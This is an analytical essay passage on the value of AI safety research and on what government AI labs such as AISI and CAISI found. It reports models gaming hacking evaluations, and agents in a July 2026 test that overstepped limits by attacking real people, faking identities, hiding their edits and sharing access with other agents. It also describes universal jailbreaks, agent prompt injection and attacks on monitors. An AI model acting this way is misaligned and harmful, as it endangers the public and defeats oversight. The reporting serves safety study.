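In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved its main effort to a new programme to find a way to build AI without gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network's numbers that developers use to train today's models. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that this programme had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

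MIRI later scaled back its mathematical research. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities, after losing hope that technical research would succeed in time. In 2024 it announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

Of these examples, the 2017 programme best supports Hanson's side. The researchers bet that they could find a different foundation for AI, while companies kept improving the one they already had. In the small model, *r* was low because so much depended on what kind of AI people would build.

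But another reason Soares gave for stopping was that the work was going too slowly for the time left. An earlier start could have helped, if the project could have succeeded at all. The mathematical research is harder to judge, because the researchers are still working on it and it may yet help with systems that don't exist. In its 2024 update, MIRI judged that the whole field, including MIRI's own work, had made little progress compared with what is needed.

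### Why famous cases mislead

These three cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember preference learning because millions of them use products that rely on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is well known partly because of what its authors did next. One of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. MIRI's setbacks are easy to find because it published them, whereas many organisations drop failed projects without telling anyone.

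The bias could be large. Suppose 20 of 100 early projects transfer, and ten years later people remember 15 of those successes and one of the 80 failures. Anyone who estimated *r* from the projects they had heard of would get 15 out of 16, or 94%, when the true figure is 20%. A critic who collected only embarrassing failures could underestimate *r* instead.

LeCun's comparison has the same weakness. Jet airliners are still in use because engineers managed to make them safe. Hydrogen passenger airships also had decades of development, but the industry gave them up after the Hindenburg burned in 1937. Someone who looks only at technologies still in use will conclude that safety problems always get solved.

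The five problems from 2016 are a slightly better sample because Amodei and colleagues chose them before anyone knew how they would turn out. Most are still relevant. Casper and colleagues called scalable oversight an open problem in 2023, and the trouble Claude's vending machine had outside Anthropic's offices is a small example of distributional shift. Safe exploration seems less important for language models than for robots, since language models do most of their learning before anyone relies on them. But five problems from a single paper can't settle the general question, and the paper's fame was one reason to look at it.

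Paul Christiano, the first author of the preference experiment, was less positive about the wider field. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he wrote that much earlier work on aligning AI with human aims seemed to address problems that human feedback already solves, and to miss the important ways it fails. He has a stake in human feedback, but if he is right, a lot of early research had a low *r*. A funder could get a better estimate of *r* by listing every project it paid for in a given year, successful or not, and checking ten years later which ones anybody used.

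### Can early safety research backfire?

Under the model's assumptions, early research has no effect at worst. Some critics think it can do harm by speeding up AI development or making AI look safer than it is.

Critics' main example of safety research speeding up AI development is preference learning, which made language models more pleasant to use and therefore easier to sell. The discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* contains only guesses about the size of this effect. One critic suggested that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment, and gave most of the credit to human feedback. Someone replied that this was 2–5% of the world's AI investment at the time, and estimated that withholding ChatGPT altogether would have delayed very powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic answered that money drawn in by ChatGPT would probably speed up AI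 several times more per dollar than most AI spending.

Christiano's main defence was that other methods worked nearly as well and that somebody would soon have developed this one anyway. Critics replied that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which they thought was trained without human feedback, behaved so badly that it was hardly a viable product. They also pointed out that if somebody else would soon have done the work, its benefits for safety were small too. The answer was that doing something sooner still matters. That seems right, but it applies equally to the harm, so a defender has to show that having the method earlier helped safety more than speeding up AI development by a few weeks hurt it.

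Christiano also argued that holding back useful methods would make AI improve more abruptly later, when someone used the methods that had built up. People would then have less time to study the most dangerous systems, and he expects safety research to be most useful once those systems exist. A commenter objected that it would be better still if everyone agreed not to rush. Without such an agreement, Christiano's argument is somewhat persuasive, but people could also use it to excuse almost any acceleration.

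The objection is much weaker for other kinds of safety research. A company can't sell a test of whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. Testing still carries some of this risk because developers can use some tests as targets in training, but a lab can reduce it by keeping the most sensitive tests private.

The worry about false reassurance is more serious. Casper and colleagues note that models trained on human approval can sound confident when they are wrong, which can earn them better ratings. A polished model may therefore have hidden faults that would be visible in a cruder one. One reply is that developers can still train models without human feedback and study those. Another is that human feedback gives researchers realistic examples of systems that mislead the people who judge them.

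These replies help researchers more than the public, who see only the finished product. Casper and colleagues recommend combining several safety methods and having companies disclose how they use human feedback, so that outsiders can look for the faults it leaves.

Hanson worries about a different harm, that researchers who keep announcing that dangerous AI is about to arrive may find that nobody listens when it does. Enthusiasts have been predicting space colonies for 50 years, for example, and he thinks people will be slow to believe them if the time ever comes. He says researchers can avoid this by arguing that the danger is possible and should be addressed, as one would with a pipe that could burst, without claiming that it is imminent. He thinks having fewer enthusiasts would also help, since experts can't control what their supporters say.

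Finally, safety research might slow down only the companies that use it, which could let careless ones take the lead. This didn't happen with training on human feedback, because it made products better and all the leading developers wanted it. If a safeguard costs money and attracts no customers, governments might have to impose the same requirement on every company, and they may not yet know what to require.

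### Preparing before anyone knows which rules are needed

Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding how, an approach he and his co-author Christoph Winter call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid restrictive rules for now but build up the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate much more advanced AI competently.

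Bullock wants governments to start by learning more. They could protect employees who report dangers, require companies to disclose certain information, and set up secure ways to share it between agencies and with other governments. They should also make it easier to hire experts and encourage companies to protect their models from theft. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock add that agencies should be able to update legal definitions faster than legislatures can amend statutes. This might have helped the drafters of the EU's AI Act, who left language models out.

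They think governments should do this early because institutions take a long time to build. A government that waits until the risks are obvious may not have enough time to recruit and train people. Ord similarly wrote that nearsightedness affects money, influence and other general resources least, because people can redirect them when they learn more.

In the model, general preparation has a high *r* and perhaps a modest *k*. With *r* = 0.8 and *k* = 2, its expected value is 1.6, the same as for the long shot with *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 8. But general preparation yields nothing only one time in five, while the long shot yields nothing four times in five. A government that can fund only a few projects therefore has good reason to prefer general preparation.

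Bullock says these measures would not significantly hinder innovation. That is plausible for hiring and for protecting whistleblowers, which mostly cost taxpayers' money. Reporting requirements take companies' time, and how much time depends on how much governments ask for.

Libertarians may fear that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and Bullock admits he can't promise it won't. People who already favour strict rules will think his plan too weak, but he replies that it would still leave them better off than they are now. MIRI would prefer an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, but supports something similar as a second choice. It wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decide they must.

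Capacity can also disappear. A reader of Bullock's article said that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator that deals with technology companies. The reader doubted that an agency could build up expert staff if the president could fire any of them at will. The US AI Safety Institute was quickly repurposed, which suggests that this danger is real. To make its preparations last, a government would have to protect its expert staff as well as fund them.

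Another reader thought the hardest part would be deciding when to use the new powers. Tracking AI progress could help. Hanson said in 2019 that it might be time to set up a system for this, so that people would find out when to do more. AISI already does part of this by measuring how long a task models can complete. Officials would still have to decide in advance which result would make them act. Otherwise, they could watch the numbers rise for years and always find a reason to wait for the next result.

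## What have government labs found and changed?

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 frontier models, and its published results make up most of the evidence on what a government lab can do. The tests clearly found things, but it is harder to establish whether the findings were true and came in time, whether anyone acted on them, and whether the resulting fixes lasted.

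### Two years of measurements

AISI brought its results together in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Models had improved in every area it tested, often from almost nothing:

| Task | Earlier result | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to a person with under a year's experience | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
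| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | 60% above them |

The biology figures are relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the best models scored about 61%. The copying tasks are 11 of the 20 in AISI's full set. Models did best at early steps, such as obtaining computing power, and worse at later ones. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed at copying themselves in the real world, and it had no evidence of a model trying to do so unprompted.

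AISI also studied how much models help beginners by asking people without scientific training to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). As a hypothetical example, if 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. The model group's odds would then be about 1.18, which is a 54% chance of success, or between 41% and 66% across the confidence interval.

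Someone with a written protocol is still far from producing a virus. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with a model could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The second result is weaker evidence of the model's help than it seems, because keen participants might both ask more questions and work more carefully. But studies like these measure how much a model helps a person, which is what governments worry about, whereas a question-and-answer test measures only the model's knowledge.

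AISI's staff also attacked safeguards. In every system they tested, they found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Of two systems released six months apart, the first took an expert 10 minutes to break with a publicly known method, and the second took more than 7 hours with a new one.

That comparison involves only two systems and concerns biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. AISI found that most other kinds of request got through much more easily. More capable models also didn't have noticeably better defences. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that robustness depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into it, which is useful for a government to know because it means careless companies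 could do better.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In December 2025, AISI reported that frontier models still struggled with realistic cyberattacks with many stages. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. On one range with nine stages, models rarely completed the second or third.

This was out of date within four months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to the blog post *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32 step attack line*. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and The Star reports that security experts cited them widely.

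The Last Ones had weak defences and a planted route for models to find. AISI then built harder ranges, and in December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for the hardest one. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. The network separates office work, administration and research, and has no planted weaknesses. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research section.

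| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. At a rate of 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be only about 5% (0.78¹²). Sol's failures are less informative. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

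AISI also found that, besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. No model had done this in AISI's earlier ranges.

### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. This makes sense for measuring ability, since an attacker may find a way round them, but the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was watching the network either, whereas a real company's security staff might notice an intruder within 15 hours and cut off access.

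Zorz lists further limits. One set of Windows protections was turned off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. These differences could make an attack easier, but the lack of users could also make it harder, because there were no careless employees to fool.

The most awkward limit was that AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services inside the network without first breaking into the machines on its edge. The test therefore measured what a model can do once it is already inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test models starting from inside and outside the network separately.

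AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a human partner could make the models more dangerous. That is a fair description of their general hacking skill, but not of their ability to break in from outside, because the test accidentally made breaking in easier.

The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected it to last much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Success rates on Zero Energy can no longer be used to measure improvement beyond GPT-6.2 Astra, but time and cost can. GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time and cost 61% less than its predecessor.

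### Can a lab trust its own scores?

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. For example, a model might find a solution online instead of breaking into the target. A lab that counts this as a success overestimates the model's skill at the intended task.

Discarding every run with cheating would also be a problem, because hackers too look for unexpected ways round obstacles. Testers therefore need to record how a model succeeded as well as whether it did, which takes a lot of reading when one run uses tens of millions of tokens. AISI has released software called Transect that helps people follow an agent's work.

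Other errors make models look too weak. In an experiment described in the Trends Report, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, and its score on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also needed only about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate.

AISI's mistakes have also skewed its tests in both directions. The router error in Zero Energy made the task easier, while faulty instructions in a test that July led some models to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. A result may therefore be wrong because of a lab's own engineering as well as the opacity of the system it tests. AISI disclosed both errors, so readers can discount the results accordingly. Outsiders would struggle to detect such errors if a lab didn't disclose them.

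### Did Zero Energy change OpenAI's decisions?

OpenAI rates the dangers of its own models, and its highest rating is "Critical". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, a model qualifies for this rating in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems by itself
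- carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction.

Zero Energy tests the second ability almost directly, and AISI says the results support the rating for both Astra models. But OpenAI had already reached that conclusion. Constantin dates AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, before the model's launch. OpenAI published its own "Critical" rating for the model on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December.

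The independent check still has some value, because a government lab reached a compatible answer with a test that the company didn't design. The lab also tested the model before it was on sale, although *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had described reports in September that both companies might stop giving AISI their new models.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk hacking requests and extra vetting for customers who want fewer restrictions. Thesis9 reports OpenAI's statement that this followed AISI's testing, but that doesn't show that the testing caused the changes. OpenAI may well have planned the safeguards earlier, since it had its own evidence that the model was dangerous and published its rating only four days after AISI's tests ended.

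GPT-6 Astra is a less favourable case, because the public learned of its performance on Zero Energy almost three months after OpenAI released it on 3 September.

The NCSC responded too, urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. This use of a lab's findings is important because it doesn't depend on the AI company. The Trends Report calls the time between defenders learning of an ability and attackers getting cheap access to it an "adaptation buffer". A hospital that uses that time to update its software is safer even after open models catch up.

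### Weaknesses that companies repaired

In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI, the American government centre, had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misleads the agent could have taken over the session and impersonated the customer on other sites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day of receiving the report.

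This case meets the first four of the five conditions fairly well. CAISI found a problem, a working attack showed it was real, and OpenAI fixed it within a day. The product was already in use, so an attacker could have exploited the flaw first, but the quick repair left little time for that. The repair was probably quick partly because the flaw was a bug in ordinary software, which is easier to correct than a model's tendency to obey a cleverly worded request.

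AISI has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks under voluntary agreements. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that such work finds and fixes vulnerabilities before people use the systems widely. The Trends Report's chapter on safeguards supports part of this claim. It says that some systems became much harder to break after companies added layers of defence and put more effort into finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks.

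But the chapter doesn't date individual repairs or separate AISI's contribution from the companies' own work. So the increase from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours shows that defences improved, but not how much of the improvement was due to AISI.

It is also unclear how long the improvement lasted. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the hours of expert labour matter less. Companies can test their defences against the method, but it is also a reason not to treat the 7-hour figure as permanent.

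AISI's Control Red Team has since started to test another kind of defence by attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally to catch their own models misbehaving.

### Agents that attacked real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff checked the agent's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real, public program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

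The test compared seven models on two simulated networks over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such acts between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a program that other people use. It researched the volunteers who maintained the program, invented several identities and used them to pressure one volunteer to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

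The volunteer refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions had caused real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

Apparently, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included such acts, compared with one of Sol's 35 (3%). The other five models completed 44 runs without any. The rule of three would put their combined rate below about 7%, but it requires independent runs, and these were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used them. CyberScoop reports that, according to OpenAI, Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left behind. So Sol's rate might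 have been lower if Mythos 5 had not gone first.

### What AISI concluded about the causes

The agents were trying to complete their task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or given them limits on what they could do on the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed.

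The models may have thought the people were part of a simulation. In its first account, AISI called the evidence on this mixed. Its later reconstruction of the test, described earlier, gave more reason to treat the behaviour as misalignment.

AISI also blamed its own decisions. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. General network security monitoring caught the agents three days after their first act. AISI's safety rules for testing had gone out of date along with its test scores, so the sceptics' argument about adaptability also applies to a lab's own precautions.

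AISI had already been paying attention to containment. In March 2026 it published a benchmark of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a test runs. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. But the July agents didn't need to break out, because AISI had given them internet access.

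AISI wrote that this was precisely the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in a "controlled evaluation". That is only partly convincing. The test did reveal a dangerous tendency that companies needed to know about, but it involved volunteers on GitHub who hadn't agreed to take part, and the institute had no control over how they would respond.

### What changed before testing resumed

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised three changes before it restarted them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports on 1 October that it had made all three, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most testing:

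- It tightened controls on internet access, which testers now have to justify instead of getting it by default.
- It introduced monitoring that follows a test as it runs, so that it can flag or block acts outside the exercise.
- It reviewed the design of its tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

More work remained. The pause also kept AISI from running its most dangerous tests on new models for about two months. The results would have been most useful then, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause.

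In the meantime, AISI turned the incident into a new test by building simulations in which a model could attack invented open-source projects, with no real people involved. GPT-6 Astra did so without authorisation in 29.2% of them (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI found that earlier OpenAI models did this less often. The institute can now run the same simulations on each new model.

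CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also promised to review its procedures for outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access and when a test should stop. Companies had similar incidents in their own tests that summer, so AISI's lessons apply to them too.

### CAISI and Chinese models

Part of CAISI's job is to assess Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported on models from the company DeepSeek. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

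The second figure matters more for most users. A high refusal rate would offer limited protection against a determined criminal, who can remove the safeguards from any downloaded model. But a business that lets an agent read its email needs to know how easily a stranger could take control of the agent by sending a message. CAISI can't make DeepSeek fix the problem, but it can help buyers choose another model or add their own protections.

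In a joint preliminary assessment published in July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking, though such leads have usually lasted only months.

The American government also wants to spread American AI abroad, so it has an interest in Chinese models looking bad. That doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, and its British partner's involvement in the Kimi K3 assessment gives readers some protection against bias. Independent researchers can offer more protection by downloading open models and repeating the tests, but they can't easily check AISI's findings about an unreleased OpenAI model this way.

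### Singapore's part in joint tests

Smaller institutes have contributed mostly to methods. In July 2025 the international network of institutes published a joint exercise on testing AI agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on hacking.

The participants in Singapore's part ran tests in nine languages. They studied how safely two models behaved as agents and how well models judged other agents' behaviour, which matters because labs often use one model to grade another. They were more interested in the problems of running such tests than in the scores.

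Testing in several languages can reveal a weakness that testing only in English would miss. The Trends Report warns that an attacker may get past a company's defences by talking to a capable model in a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The exercise improved testing methods but was not said to have made any particular system safer, so its value depends on how many testers adopt those methods.

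### Sixty grants for alignment research

AISI also funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project and said new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. The average grant would be £450,000 if all the money went to those 60 projects.

Ten months is too short a time to judge them. If one in five proves useful for later systems, as in the earlier invented example, the project would produce 12 successes and 48 failures.

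AISI could make the 60 projects easier to judge fairly by keeping a public record of them all and of who uses their results. A government funder also has to judge them slightly differently from a scientist, because some might produce excellent papers that companies ignore or would have paid for anyway.

### How much safer has any of this made people?

The results above include no estimate of how much a lab has reduced the chance of a disaster. The five conditions are a rougher way to judge the main findings. All of these findings meet the first condition, because in each case a lab found something.

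| Finding | True? | In time? | Acted on? | Still holding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in every system | Yes, the attacks worked | Varied | Some companies strengthened defences | Partly; the stronger defences also failed, but more slowly |
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Yes, the attack worked | After launch | OpenAI fixed them in a day | Unclear |
| Astra models solved Zero Energy | Yes, with a head start | Before launch for GPT-6.2 Astra | The NCSC issued advice; effect on OpenAI unclear | No fix to judge yet |
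| GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated projects | Yes, in simulations | 25 days after launch | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse | Yes, for the versions tested | After release | Left to users | Nobody can recall the copies |

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, an independent testing group, review the July incident. The review would be a useful check on AISI's account of its own mistakes, although METR works closely with AISI and helps develop its testing software. A review of one incident also couldn't show whether AISI's other work makes people safer.

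The hardest question to answer is what would have happened without the lab. A method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake could help. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, a company and a government lab could search the same model for weaknesses separately and then compare their lists.

Suppose the company finds 20 weaknesses, the lab finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The lab has then found 5 that the company missed. The company found 10 of the lab's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total, including about 5 that neither team found. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will find the weaknesses that are easy to find. It also counts a trivial flaw the same as a dangerous one. But the number that only the lab found doesn't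 depend on the two-thirds assumption, and it would show how much the outside search had added by the time the two teams compared lists.

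## Can a government lab get access and make its findings count?

A lab can learn what a company missed only if it can test the company's model. AISI and CAISI can't order a company to fix a model or delay its release, so someone else has to act on what they find.

### What each level of access allows a tester to conclude

Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface, which is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. Measuring the model's ability this way is much harder, because a refusal may mean either that the model can't do the task or that a safeguard stopped it. When safeguards block a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A customer who gave Fable 5 a set of hacking tasks might therefore be partly testing Opus 4.8.

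Early access lets a lab run its tests before the public has the model, when a warning is most useful. A few days can be enough if the tests are ready. For example, AISI ran Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November. But the developer may keep changing the model until launch, so the lab needs to know whether it tested the final version.

If the company switches off the safeguards, the lab can measure what the model itself can do. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, and the model then completes the attack 80% of the time. The attacker succeeds 4% of the time. The success rate is also 4% with a much weaker model that completes only 5% of attacks but has safeguards that fail 80% of the time. The two models look equally dangerous through the public interface. But if someone publishes a jailbreak that always works, the attacker's success rate rises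 to 80% with the first model and only 5% with the second. A lab that can test with the safeguards on and off can tell these models apart.

With access to a model's internals, researchers can run the experiments described earlier, in which they suppress a pattern linked to awareness of being tested and see whether behaviour changes. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem when models detect tests and adjust their behaviour. He contrasts such models with COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, so a court could remove most of that opacity by forcing disclosure.

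Rost presents his findings as hypotheses because they rest on his own ratings of six cases. Even if he is right, a lab can still use internal access to find out how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects a result. Without that access, the lab has to rely on what the company tells it.

### America's early-access framework

CAISI has voluntary agreements with most of the leading American AI companies to test their models before launch, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. In spring 2026, the White House considered a more formal review after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration had no authority to make such reviews compulsory but could build a voluntary system with CAISI's existing tools.

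President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. An earlier version would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but the final one allows 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works roughly as follows:

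1. Government agencies develop secret tests of hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get it early.

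The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence and gives CAISI no stated role. The NSA decides which models matter, while the Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST. Giving the NSA that decision makes some sense for hacking, which it knows well, but the order contains no similar process for biological or chemical dangers.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order rules out a licence but creates something a licensing system would need, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That secrecy makes the threshold hard for outsiders to judge.

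### Two Claude models leave the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. In the weeks before launch, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

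Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

The export controls were triggered by a report from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Administration officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken their request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). They also believed that the method gave users the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A source close to the company said that officials gave no details at first and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

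Anthropic disputed the danger as well. By its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same weaknesses, and all eight it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

A government lab could have answered this question. The other models were already available, so CAISI could have repeated the comparison and published it. Instead, the public has to rely on a company that badly wanted its product back. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that the government's justification rested on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation.

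CAISI's documented part came after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's method. The classifier blocked the method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers then tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that CAISI tested the new classifiers.

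The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. So CAISI's testing probably helped to end the ban, but there is no sign that the testing caused it. If CAISI really thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its finding was an argument against the ban. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so nobody outside can check whether Anthropic summarised its view fairly.

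### A request that was hard to refuse

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

OpenAI said it had shown the government the model's abilities beforehand, but neither side seems to have published a test result that explains the restriction. CAISI may have found something worrying, or officials may have wanted time to prepare regardless of what the tests showed. OpenAI did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

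The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government had forced the best models of a rival, Anthropic, off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the Cato Institute both concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Center fears that an administration could use it to favour friendly companies or punish critics. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February.

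A government lab can't remove that suspicion by itself, but published tests would make it easier to tell a safety decision from a political one.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

American policy then affected Britain. In September, Anthropic made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to certain American organisations, and not to AISI. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

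The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Kelly notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. AISI could presumably still test these models as an ordinary customer, but by then an attacker could do the same.

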